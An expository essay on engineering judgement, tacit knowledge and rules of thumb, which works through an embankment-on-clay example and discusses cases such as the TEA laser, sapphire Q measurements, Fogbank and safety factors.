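# Tacit knowledge and heuristics in expert engineering judgement

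## What is engineering judgement, and why is calculation not enough?

Engineering judgement is a reasoned decision or estimate that a qualified engineer makes where evidence and calculation do not settle the matter. Engineers use it to choose the strength to assume for a batch of concrete, to decide whether a cracked bridge can stay open, and to reject a computer's answer. It draws on formal theory, rules of thumb, a quick sense of what looks right, and tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person can do but which the person has not stated or cannot fully state. Since its 2019–2020 cycle, ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States, has expected graduates to be able to "use engineering judgment to draw conclusions". *Theorizing engineering judgment at the intersection of decision making and identity* (Francis, Paretti and Riedner, 2022) points out that teachers nonetheless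 have few workable frameworks for developing or assessing the skill.

An engineer must decide how high to build an embankment, a long bank of compacted earth, to carry a road across soft clay. If the bank is too high, the clay gives way and the bank slides sideways with the road on top. If it is too low, the road floods. The site measures 100 m by 50 m and the clay is 10 m deep, which makes 50,000 cubic metres. The engineer has ten borings, each 0.1 m wide and 10 m deep. Each brings up π × 0.05² × 10, or about 0.08 cubic metres, so the ten together bring up about 0.8 cubic metres, leaving all but about one part in 64,000 of the clay unseen.

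Sampling error depends on the number of observations and hardly at all on the share of the whole they make up. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), an address to geotechnical engineers (those who work with soil and rock), rejects as bad statistics the idea that the problem with borings is the tiny fraction of the ground they sample. An American election poll questions perhaps 1,000 of 100 million voters, or one in 100,000, which is a smaller fraction than the ten borings sample. The embankment engineer is worse off than the pollster because ten is a small number and small samples vary far more than most people expect.

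Another problem, which engineers mostly ignore, is that statistical formulas assume a random sample, and engineers almost never drill at random. They put borings where they suspect the worst ground, or where the design is most sensitive. Baecher compares this to the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll of its mostly wealthy readers, which predicted that Landon would beat Roosevelt for the US presidency. Landon carried two states. Ten borings in the ten worst-looking spots make the clay seem worse than it is, and only someone who knows why engineers chose those spots can correct for it.

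### Where judgement enters the design

Between the soil borings and the finished drawings, an engineer must make six choices that no calculation determines: what to model, which failure to guard against, what values to assign to the soil's properties, how much safety margin to leave, whether to believe the result, and when to stop investigating.

The borings show ten columns of ground, and the engineer must draw what lies between them. Suppose three of the columns contain a finger-thick layer of sand. The sand could be a continuous sheet, which would let water escape and help the clay gain strength under load, or three separate pockets, which would have almost no effect. The engineer's final drawing is the geological model, and every later calculation depends on it.

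The engineer also has to consider how the bank might fail. It could slide along a curved surface through the clay soon after construction, squeeze the clay out sideways, or sink for years until the road is unusable. Each failure needs its own calculation, which an engineer will do only after thinking of that failure. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, investigators found that nearly all the floodwall failures had begun in the ground rather than in the walls themselves.

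Choosing a strength for the clay takes judgement even when there are measurements. Suppose each of the ten borings yields one reading, and the readings average 20 kilopascals (kPa, a unit of pressure and strength) with a standard deviation of 6 kPa, a 30% scatter that is common in soil data. The average is usually a better guide than the lowest reading, because a slide involves a large volume of clay in which strong and weak spots partly cancel. Along a levee many kilometres long, though, the strength of the weakest stretch matters most. Some of the scatter also comes from the testing rather than the clay. Baecher argues that if all of it were real, structures on soil would fail far more often than they do.

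Other errors do not show up in the scatter. If the ten readings are independent, scatter alone makes the average uncertain by about 6/√10, or 1.9 kPa, and ninety more borings would reduce that to 0.6 kPa. But if the testing device reads 3 kPa too high, the average from a hundred borings will have the same 3 kPa error as the average from ten, and the engineer has to suspect this bias before anyone can remove it.

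The margin usually takes the form of a safety factor, the ratio of a structure's estimated strength to the load it is expected to carry. How large it should be depends on the consequences of a failure and who would bear them. At the Panama Canal, slopes slide nearly every year, and the canal authority treats slides that cost less than $10 million as an ordinary operating expense. A slope above a school would need a larger safety factor, even if the soil data were the same.

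The engineer must then decide whether to believe the result. GeoPrac's *Ralph Peck on Engineering Judgement (Video)* summarises a 1991 interview with Peck, one of the best-known American geotechnical engineers. He wanted engineers to have a "sense of proportion", so that they could look at a calculation and see whether its order of magnitude was right. He also described engineers who had solved the wrong problem because they accepted an unrealistic limit on how far a structure could move, without asking where the limit came from or whether exceeding it would harm the structure. Engineers can make this mistake even when their arithmetic is correct.

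Finally, investigation costs money, and it has to end somewhere. Suppose the engineer thinks it an even chance that a weak seam runs under the site, and commissions a survey that has a 30% chance of detecting such a seam if it is there. The survey finds nothing. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the seam is there all the same:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

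An engineer who had started from 10%, because the geology of the district makes such seams rare, would end at about 7%. The survey and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the engineer's initial estimate. That difference could affect the decision to drill further, since a 41% chance of a weak seam would justify more drilling and a 7% chance might not. Engineers can also keep learning during construction. Karl Terzaghi, the founder of soil mechanics, proposed a "learn-as-you-go" approach, which Peck later named the observational method, in which engineers build, measure how the ground responds, and adjust.

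### Judgement, intuition, analysis and rules of thumb

The engineer could work out a height for the bank in several ways. Analysis is deliberate, step-by-step reasoning that can be written down and checked, such as a calculation of the forces along a possible slide. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple procedure that ignores some information and usually gives a good enough answer. For embankments on clay, one such rule fits on a single line and needs little more than the clay's strength. Intuition, or gut feeling, is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps or cues that produced it, as when an engineer glances at the drawing and feels that the bank is too steep. Engineering judgement can use all three, and it includes deciding how much to trust each.

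Official definitions concentrate on who may exercise judgement and what record they must leave. The US Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), a manual on road signs, signals and markings, defines engineering judgement as evaluating "available pertinent information" and applying appropriate principles and practices to decide how to design, use, install or operate a traffic control device. A professional engineer with traffic expertise, or someone working under that engineer's supervision, must do it. The manual defines an "engineering study" in almost identical words, except that a study also involves "analysis" and the engineer must document it in writing, which is not required for judgement.

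How far such judgement may override a written rule has been disputed. In 2009 FHWA added a sentence forbidding engineers to modify or compromise the manual's mandatory "Standard" statements on the basis of judgement or a study. State transport departments objected, and FHWA (2012) issued another rule to clarify what a Standard is and how engineers may use judgement.

In *A Plea for Judgment*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2011) describes judgement as the disposition, including the ability, to act as competent members of a discipline act. For Davis, someone who knows everything engineers know but lacks this disposition may be useful as a reference but is not an engineer. He distinguishes judgement from two things people confuse with it, arbitrary choice and following a procedure. A person can choose to bet on heads in a fair coin toss but cannot judge it the better bet, because there are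 no reasons either way. A procedure such as long division leads everyone who follows it correctly to the same answer. Judgement needs reasons that favour different options, so two equally skilled engineers can settle on different designs for a skyscraper, or different heights for the embankment, without either necessarily having made a mistake.

Davis admits that he has marked only some of the concept's boundaries, not defined it. Engineering educators have since tried to define it by consensus. In *Defining Engineering Judgment*, Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025) asked a panel of 18, including 16 academics, to rate the relevance of 14 conceptions from the literature from 1 to 5 over three anonymous rounds. Decision making amid competing demands scored highest at 4.88, followed by applying one's knowledge or experience at 4.82. Telling important details from unimportant ones, which includes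 defining the right problem, scored 4.59. Creativity scored lowest at 3.00, with wide disagreement, although Davis thinks that much good judgement lies in inventing the options.

*Integrating Engineering Judgment Instruction into a Design Course* (Dickerson and Clark, 2026) sets out the fuller definition that came out of this work, in which judgement is a "systematic process" where a professional applies explicit and tacit knowledge, accounts for uncertainty and constraints, and repeatedly evaluates possible solutions. This fits poorly with Davis's view that a good engineer often simply sees the only way to go, almost instantly, and that this seeing is judgement too. Davis counts "My gut says that seal won't hold" as a judgement, but warns that "intuition" is a dangerously ambiguous word because some people also use it for a kind of insight that cannot be wrong, whereas any judgement can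 be.

### Chance and ignorance

Some of the embankment engineer's uncertainty is about chance. Nobody knows how much rain will fall during construction, but rainfall records show how often wet seasons come. Specialists call this aleatory uncertainty and describe it with frequencies. The engineer also doesn't know the strength of the clay 6 m below a particular peg, although it has a single fixed value. This is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and the probabilities that describe it are degrees of belief. Baecher quotes Georges Matheron, who founded the statistics of mineral deposits: "probability is in the model, not in the ground".

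The distinction between chance and ignorance is less firm than it looks. Christian (2004), in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, concedes in a note that even dice would be predictable to someone who knew their speeds, their inertia and how they bounce. Earthquake engineers treat the timing of earthquakes as random, although the mechanics are probably deterministic, because nobody knows enough to predict it. On the embankment site, the engineer can fit one average strength to the whole clay layer and treat every departure from it as chance, or fit a trend that rises and falls across the same layer, which attributes less to chance. So the usual advice, that more investigation reduces ignorance but not chance, holds only once somebody has chosen a model.

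Baecher and Christian agree that most uncertainty about the ground is ignorance. This is why judgement matters so much in geotechnical work, where engineers have no long run of identical embankments on identical clay from which to count failures. Christian lists four things engineers can do about uncertainty: ignore it, be conservative, use the observational method, or put numbers on it.

Christian argues, however, that a calculated probability of failure is a lower bound, because it omits any risks the engineer did not consider. If the engineer calculates the chance of a slide through the clay but never considers an old drainage ditch under one edge of the bank, the true risk is higher than the calculated figure. But the calculated figure can also be too high if the inputs are too pessimistic. An engineer who uses all the raw scatter in the soil tests, including testing noise, may get a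 probability of failure that is far too high.

### Will better models close the gap?

Some engineers see judgement as a stopgap. Early in the twentieth century, foundation designers had little theory and relied on experience and precedent. *Engineering Judgment in the Evolution from Deterministic to Reliability-Based Foundation Design*, a 1996 paper, traces how soil mechanics changed the role of judgement after the Second World War, and how reliability theory, the calculation of failure probabilities, then changed it again. On particular questions, there is good evidence that judgement is a stopgap. Real variation in the soil is hard to separate from testing noise because most tests destroy the sample and so cannot be repeated on it, but statistical models developed partly in mining have now largely solved that problem. Outside engineering, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes showed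 that even simple statistical formulas outperform clinicians' judgements. An engineer who prefers judgement to a formula therefore needs a better reason than custom.

The opposing view is that judgement cannot go away, because someone has to choose the model and interpret the results. Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, called it modern folklore that science supplies all the knowledge in technological objects. Craftsmen, designers and engineers chose the shapes and dimensions of many everyday things without deriving them from science. Steven Vick, a geotechnical engineer, describes judgement in *Degrees of Belief* (2002) as diagnostic, inductive and interpretive. Engineers use it to work out what is going on, generalise from cases and decide what the evidence means. A calculation derives a result from given premises, so engineers have to do this work before or after it. Baecher quotes Henry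 Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, on margins: "Safe is not an engineering term". Engineers can use better soil models to estimate how likely a levee is to fail, but how much risk its residents should live with is a political question.

The analysis of New Orleans after Katrina was about as quantitative as such work gets, but it still depended on judgement. The team divided 350 miles of levees and walls into 135 reaches and computed how likely each was to breach at each water level. It had neither the time nor the money to reanalyse every reach, so it relied on old design files and, in places, on expert opinion. It organised the uncertainties in event trees, branching diagrams in which probabilities are multiplied along each path, and these grew to millions of end points for each of 76 storm scenarios. The more elaborate model involved more choices, including the use of event trees,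 which Baecher now thinks were not the best approach and might have been less powerful and more expensive than simulation.

Once an engineer has posed a well-defined question, such as how much of the scatter in the data is noise, a good model tends to beat an experienced guess, and the list of such questions keeps growing. Models have not removed the task of posing the question. The case for judgement does not depend on what computers cannot do, although people often argue it that way. *2012 Legget Medal Award acceptance speech* (McRoberts, 2012) repeats with approval the engineer Robert Legget's 1979 declaration that no computer would ever decide when a suitable foundation bed had been reached. That is a risky forecast. Even if a program chose which failure to guard against and how much margin to leave, those choices would still have to be made, and somebody would still have to decide whether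 to accept them.

Christian wants engineering judgement to rest on a "demonstrable chain of reasoning", and remarks that many engineers have learned in adversarial proceedings how embarrassing cross-examination can be when "engineering judgment" is all they can offer. McRoberts similarly equates judgement with critical thinking. But an engineer with a gut feeling that a seal won't hold may be right even if they can't show the reasoning behind it.

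## What do engineers know that they cannot write down?

An engineer who is right about the seal but can't say why knows something that shows only in use. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this "knowing how" from "knowing that", or knowledge of facts. An engineer who knows that kneading weakens clay can pass this fact on in one sentence. Getting a sample out of the ground without kneading it is an ability, and someone could know every fact about sampling and still ruin the sample.

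Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then obeying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, since an engineer can pick a sound formula and use it on ground where it doesn't apply. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, choosing the formula well would require a rule for choosing formulas, and applying that rule well would require another, without end. Engineers do sometimes choose well, so at some point they must know how to choose without consulting a rule. Adding instructions to a design manual therefore can't remove the need for judgement, because the reader must still judge when each one applies.

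Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why such abilities are hard to describe. He summed up tacit knowledge as "knowing more than we can tell", which Stapleton, Smith and Murphy (2004) quote as its definition in *Systems engineering methodologies, tacit knowledge and communities of practice*. His everyday example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was that people can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to say how. He thought that skilled people rely on particulars while attending to the whole, which makes the particulars hard to list. Someone driving a nail uses the jolts of the handle against the palm to guide the next blow, but attends to the nail. In the same way, an engineer pressing a thumb into a lump of clay relies on the pressure on the thumb but attends to the stiffness of the clay. An engineer who concentrates on the thumb loses track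 of the clay, much as pianists stumble when they start to think about their fingers.

Even a correct description may be useless to a learner. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi pointed out that cyclists stay up by steering into the fall, and that for a given lean the curve must be tighter the slower they go. For speed v and angle of lean θ, the radius of the curve is

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees the radius is about 29 m, and at half that speed it is about 7 m. Cyclists follow this formula without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

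### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks people fail to tell what they know for several unrelated reasons, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he sorts tacit knowledge by those reasons.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that anyone needs to hear it. In *'Tacit knowledge'*, a review of how researchers use the term, Gourlay retells the case of a foreman who knew that his factory was breaking its dust limit when he could no longer see the hands of a clock on the far side, a rule he could have explained to anyone who asked.

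Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can't acquire from a description because of the way human bodies and brains work. Collins's standard example is riding a bicycle. Flush riveting is an engineering example. In the 1930s, American aircraft factories switched to flush rivets, whose heads lie level with the aircraft's skin and so reduce drag. Engineers could specify dimensions and tolerances, but the feel for driving a rivet without spoiling thin metal stayed with the riveters. In principle, someone could describe the movements exactly and build a machine to make them, but the description still wouldn't give a new riveter the feel.

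Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working in it. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from city to city. Engineers need this kind of knowledge to judge how literally a contractor will read a drawing, or how large a crack would lead competent colleagues to close a bridge. This knowledge is close to what Davis means by judgement.

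The riveting case comes from *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) by Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of his field. Vincenti sorts knowledge by its use in design, and his six categories apply to the embankment like this:

| Vincenti's category | Example from the embankment |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A wide bank of compacted earth can carry a road |
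| Criteria and specifications | The safety factor the bank must reach |
| Theoretical tools | The calculation of forces along a possible slide |
| Quantitative data | The measured strength of the clay |
| Practical considerations | How near the edge a heavy roller can run |
| Design instrumentalities | Knowing which failure to check first and when a rough answer will do |

An engineer can look up most of the concepts, criteria, tools and data. Practical considerations usually come from time on site. Books only partly cover what Vincenti calls design instrumentalities, the procedures, ways of thinking and judgement that designers use in their work.

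Vincenti also describes how engineers put numbers to what pilots could feel. After the First World War, American pilots could tell whether an aeroplane handled well, but designers had no numerical targets. Over about 25 years, engineers and test pilots measured how aircraft behaved and compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions. By 1943 they had written specifications, including one for how much harder a pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra g of acceleration.

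### Copying a laser and a measurement

Collins's early evidence came from laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and in "The TEA Set" (1974), Collins followed the British laboratories that set out to build their own. None succeeded from written sources alone. The builders who did succeed had been in contact with someone who had already made a working one, though such contact didn't guarantee success. Advice from go-betweens who had never built the laser was not enough.

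The length of one electrical lead in the laser was critical, because a long lead slows the surge of current and the gas then tends to spark instead of lasing. Builders who kept to the traditional design had short leads without realising that the length mattered, so they couldn't have warned anyone. The evidence comes from a handful of laboratories, and contact may have given builders confidence as well as technique. A physicist told Collins that another type, the helium-neon laser, takes so much patience that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

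*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a better-documented case. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A crystal ringing at frequency f takes Q/(πf) seconds to fall to about 37% of its starting amplitude. The small sapphire crystals rang at around 40,000 cycles a second, so this decay takes under three minutes at a Q of 2 × 10⁷ and about 13 minutes at a Q of 10⁸. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A Moscow group had been reporting values up to 4 × 10⁸ for twenty years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had passed about 5 × 10⁷.

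In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group worked for three more weeks on a piece of sapphire Checkhov left behind, tried twenty ways of hanging it, and measured no more than 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another piece. After a week the group measured more than 10⁸, and got a similar result with an American-grown crystal. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

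The measurement is difficult because the crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the Q look lower than it is. Checkhov used a very short thread, which made it less likely that thread and crystal would vibrate together. He pumped the air out for about half as long as the Glasgow group did, accepting a worse vacuum in trial runs so that he could do more of them. Above all, he was patient and would go on for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts, whereas the Glasgow group had been inclined to accept a value that came up several times in a morning.

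The thread also needed grease. The Moscow group had said so in a book, which suggested pork fat, but the exact amount can't be put into words. One experimenter told Collins that he judged the amount by the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow group copied him, found that only some people's skin worked, and wrote "Fred-grease" in the laboratory notebook.

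Checkhov could have described the thread length and the vacuum in a letter if he had known that Glasgow was doing something different. Collins calls this mismatched salience, where each side attends to different features and neither knows what to ask. The Glasgow group, however, had to be shown how to judge the grease. Collins found no transfer of the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, such as the ability to speak a native language, because the two groups already shared a scientific culture. Personal contact may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. But the visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Moscow figures were genuine, which kept the group going through months of failure.

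### Losing the ability to make something

If skill passes mainly from person to person, it can be lost when experts stop training successors. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how he and fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi investigated whether nuclear weapons skills could be lost this way. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, without seeking classified information. The designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, yet they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it. They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. By their account, a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. A designer who tried to write a classified textbook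 of the craft gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

Physicists had expected building the first atomic bomb to be far simpler than it was. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb, yet still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Its leader said they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons work stopped for perhaps two generations, a country would have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them from documents.

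Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of the Soviet effort went into building an industry from nothing, which would have taken years however good the instructions were. MacKenzie concedes that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban, which people whose skill depended on testing would have had reason to oppose. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, although most of those countries had little contact with earlier programmes. Later teams also had the great advantage of knowing that the task was possible, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. Losing know-how would slow rearmament but not make it impossible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

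The United States nearly suffered such a loss with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish in 2000. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NNSA had made Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and then lost almost all the staff who knew it. NNSA had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant. The replacement factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

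GAO blamed management more than lost knowledge. NNSA had recognised the risk in 2000 and planned for it, but it underused the pilot plant and put off work on the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA disputed GAO's account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied that it had lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the job. Both accounts could be true if the recipe was incomplete. An article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later in 2009 explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered, and a modern cleaning step had been removing it.

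### Inexpressible, or not yet expressed?

The designer's abandoned textbook could mean that some knowledge can never be put into words, or only that nobody had found it worth writing down. Polanyi held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because someone must know how to read and apply even a written formula. Collins, by contrast, thinks that relational knowledge can always be put into words eventually and that scientists could in principle describe somatic skills, but that people can acquire collective knowledge only by joining the community that has it.

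Polanyi inferred from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* that a discoverer must have tacit foreknowledge of the answer. In the puzzle, people who know what they are looking for have no need to search, and people who don't know won't recognise it when they find it. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought Polanyi had made ordinary problem-solving mysterious, and replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to test candidates. An engineer may have no method for finding a bridge layout that weighs under 200 tonnes and carries the traffic, but can check any proposed layout against both conditions. Simon's answer works well when somebody can state the test, but an embankment engineer who is still deciding which failures to guard against doesn't yet have one.

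The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that much supposedly tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and that whether anyone writes it down depends on the costs and benefits. Sometimes a group has learned its manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more, and outsiders mistake the group's knowledge for something that can't be written down. Suppose a manual takes 24 months of an expert's time to write, and cuts the expert time needed to train each newcomer from three months to one. The manual makes up for the time spent writing it once twelve newcomers have used it. There were only about fifty good weapons designers in the country and their subject kept changing, so a textbook could have taken more expert time to write than it saved, even if everything in it could be put into words.

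Flying qualities fit the economists' account well, because a feeling that pilots could only report became a specification that any designer could use. The laser's short lead and the sapphire's short thread also fit it, once somebody had noticed them. Cycling and riveting fit Polanyi's account better, since the learner needs practice rather than more written instruction. The grease on the thread could fit either account. A laboratory might one day weigh it in micrograms, but in 1999 the workable method was to judge the amount by looking at the band.

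Stapleton and colleagues side with Polanyi in criticising systems engineers for treating knowledge as data that a company can extract and store. They cite a European project that designed factories around workers' skills, in which on-time deliveries rose from 31% to 86% and stocks of half-finished goods fell by 45%. But such a redesign changes skills, teamwork and responsibility together, so we can't tell from these figures how much the workers' unwritten knowledge contributed.

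Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged Ryle's distinction in "Knowing How" (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some particular way, that it is a way for you to ride one. They point out that "knows how to" works grammatically like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which concern facts. Against Ryle's regress, they reply that people can act on a fact they know without first consulting it. But they add that a rider must grasp the fact in a practical way, since a spectator could point at a cyclist and know that *that* is a way to ride without being able to do it. Critics reply that this practical grasp is just the ability Ryle described. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a fact that a person can express only by pointing and saying "like this" can't be written in a manual, so their argument does not help settle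 the dispute about codification.

Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Gourlay counts six ways in which researchers apply the term to individuals, from skills that people can't explain to things they would explain if asked. He would drop it for the foreman and his clock, since the foreman was aware of what he knew and only his managers were ignorant. He would also drop it for experts who can recall the explicit training behind their quick decisions. Claims that rest on a feeling need checking as well. A lime kiln operator once broke off an interview, exclaiming that the kiln didn't sound right, and couldn't or wouldn't say what he had heard. Gourlay points out that readers never learn whether anything was wrong.

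Gourlay's sharpest objection is to Collins. The laser builders with short leads did not know that short leads mattered, and Gourlay thinks calling this ignorance "knowledge" stretches the word too far. Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that answers part of the objection. The builders knew how to make a working laser, although they did not know that the lead had to be short. But Gourlay has identified a real weakness in such know-how, which works only while the unnoticed condition holds. The original Fogbank makers could produce good material as long as their supplier's ingredient stayed impure, but their skill would not have helped them notice a change.

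Collins suggests that people who succeed at a difficult procedure could publish how hard it was, as a modest remedy for the parts that nobody can yet explain. In his imagined entry, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes around seven runs of two hours each. A newcomer who has failed thirty times would then know that this is normal.

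## Why do rules of thumb work, and when do they fail?

Engineers have written down much of what they learned from experience, mostly as rules of thumb. For example, a steel beam's depth should be about a twentieth of its span, and a bolt should have at least one and a half turns of thread engaged. Most engineers couldn't prove such a rule but could name an exception to it.

Billy Koen, who taught engineering at the University of Texas, held that engineers have only heuristics to work with. In *Engineering Method*, a 2005 encyclopedia entry, he defines their method as using heuristics "to cause the best change in a poorly understood situation" with the resources they have. To Koen, a heuristic is anything that helps to solve a problem but is "in the final analysis unjustified, incapable of justification, and fallible". He counts equations and graphs as heuristics, along with advice such as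 changing existing designs only in small steps. He calls the heuristics an engineer uses at a given time that engineer's "state of the art", and thinks we should judge a design by the engineer's state of the art at the time.

Koen recalls in *The Engineering Method and the Heuristic* that the idea came to him as a student in 1965. His professor lent him a book on Gödel's proof that no workable set of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers. After reading it, Koen still had homework due that needed mathematics, so he decided that arithmetic was a heuristic, though a very good one. This goes much further than Gödel's theorem, which gives no reason to doubt ordinary addition.

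mchua (2011), in *a critique of koen*, reports an objection that a gambler on horses also uses the best available heuristics in an uncertain situation with limited money. Koen's reply was in effect that those are gambling heuristics, and engineers use engineering ones. That makes the definition circular. It also doesn't help anyone choose between heuristics, since the law of gravity and the rule about bolts both qualify. Koen is more useful on a narrower point, which is that every formula an engineer uses has conditions under which it stops working, and the formula seldom comes with a list of them.

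### The safety factor

The safety factor fits Koen's description well. Builders added spare strength long before anyone calculated it, but explicit factors seem to date from the later nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for metal in tension. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks on how strange it now looks to compute loads and stresses to 0.01% and then add a margin of 50–100%. Modern codes have split the single factor used in older ones into partial factors. European codes, for example, generally multiply a structure's permanent weight by 1.35 and the variable load on it by 1.5, because engineers know the weight of a floor more precisely than the weight of the people who will stand on it.

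A safety factor alone does not show how much the load and the strength vary. *Safety and uncertainty*, teaching material from the Norwegian university NTNU, works through a small bridge with an average load of 15 kg and an average strength of 18 kg. Its safety factor is 1.2, but the ranges of load and strength overlap so much that the bridge would be acceptable only as a cheap toy.

Larger safety factors have the same weakness. Suppose two beams each have an average strength of 30 tonnes and carry an average load of 20 tonnes, a safety factor of 1.5. The load has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, and load and strength vary independently and follow the bell curve. The first beam's strength has a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, so the margin between strength and load averages 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 tonnes, and the beam fails about once in 360 cases. The second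 beam comes from a poorer mill and its strength has a standard deviation of 7.5 tonnes, so it fails about once in ten.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both safety factors and probability calculations. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great to calculate an objective probability of failure. Nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance that a welder will do a poor job or that the designer has misunderstood the ground, but the spare strength from a safety factor gives some protection against both.

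A safety factor, however, typically guards against only one particular failure mechanism, and different mechanisms can have different factors (Doorn and Hansson, quoted in Raizer and Elishakoff, 2022, *Historical Notes*). For example, an embankment with a factor of 1.5 against sliding can still sink.

### Two rules worked out from physics

Some rules of thumb are calculations with most of the inputs already filled in. The beam rule is one of them. Take a steel beam that rests freely on a support at each end and carries an even load of w per metre over a span L. Its depth is d, its cross-section is symmetrical, E is the stiffness of steel, and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Textbook beam theory gives the bending moment at the middle, the stress at the top and bottom edges, and the deflection, which is how far the middle sags:

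moment M = wL²/8

stress = M(d/2)/I

deflection = 5wL⁴/(384EI) = 5ML²/(48EI)

The stress equation can be rearranged as M = 2 × stress × I/d. Putting this into the deflection equation cancels I, and with it the load and the exact shape of the beam:

deflection/L = (5/24) × (stress/E) × (L/d)

An ordinary steel beam with a working stress of 165 megapascals (MPa), an elastic modulus (E) of 200,000 MPa and a span-to-depth ratio (L/d) of 20 deflects by about L/291. This is within L/240, a common American limit for floors under their full load. A 10 m beam would be half a metre deep and sag 34 mm. The rule works for both light and heavy loads because an engineer who sizes the beam to reach its working stress has already allowed for the load.

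The rule also depends on the steel. Mills now sell much stronger structural steel, and an engineer who lets the working stress rise by 40%, to 231 MPa, gets a deflection of about L/208, or 48 mm for the 10 m beam, which exceeds the limit. The deflection grows because the stress rises while the stiffness, E, barely changes. Getting back to L/291 would take a beam about 0.7 m deep. Someone who learned "span over twenty" when everyone used the weaker steel could apply it correctly for years, then get bouncy floors with the same method after the steel changed.

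The one-line rule for an embankment on soft clay gives the height at which the clay fails:

failure height = 5.14 × undrained strength / unit weight

Undrained strength is the strength of clay loaded too quickly for water to escape, and unit weight is the weight of a cubic metre of the bank. A rough derivation of 5.14 starts with a long strip of load of width B and pressure q, which tips into the ground about one edge and turns a half-circle of clay with it. For each metre of strip, the load turns the clay with a moment of qB × B/2. Clay of strength s resists along an arc of length πB, at distance B from the edge, with a moment of s × πB × B. The two balance when q = 2πs, or 6.28s. Other slip surfaces need less load, and the lowest value, from the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl's work in 1920, is (2 + π)s, or 5.14s. The pressure under a bank of height H is its unit weight times H, and setting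 this equal to 5.14s gives the rule.

On the embankment site, with a strength of 20 kPa and a bank weighing 20 kN/m³, the failure height is 5.1 m. Dividing by a safety factor of 1.5 gives 3.4 m. The calculation takes a few seconds and is good enough to show that a 3 m bank is plausible and a 6 m bank is not.

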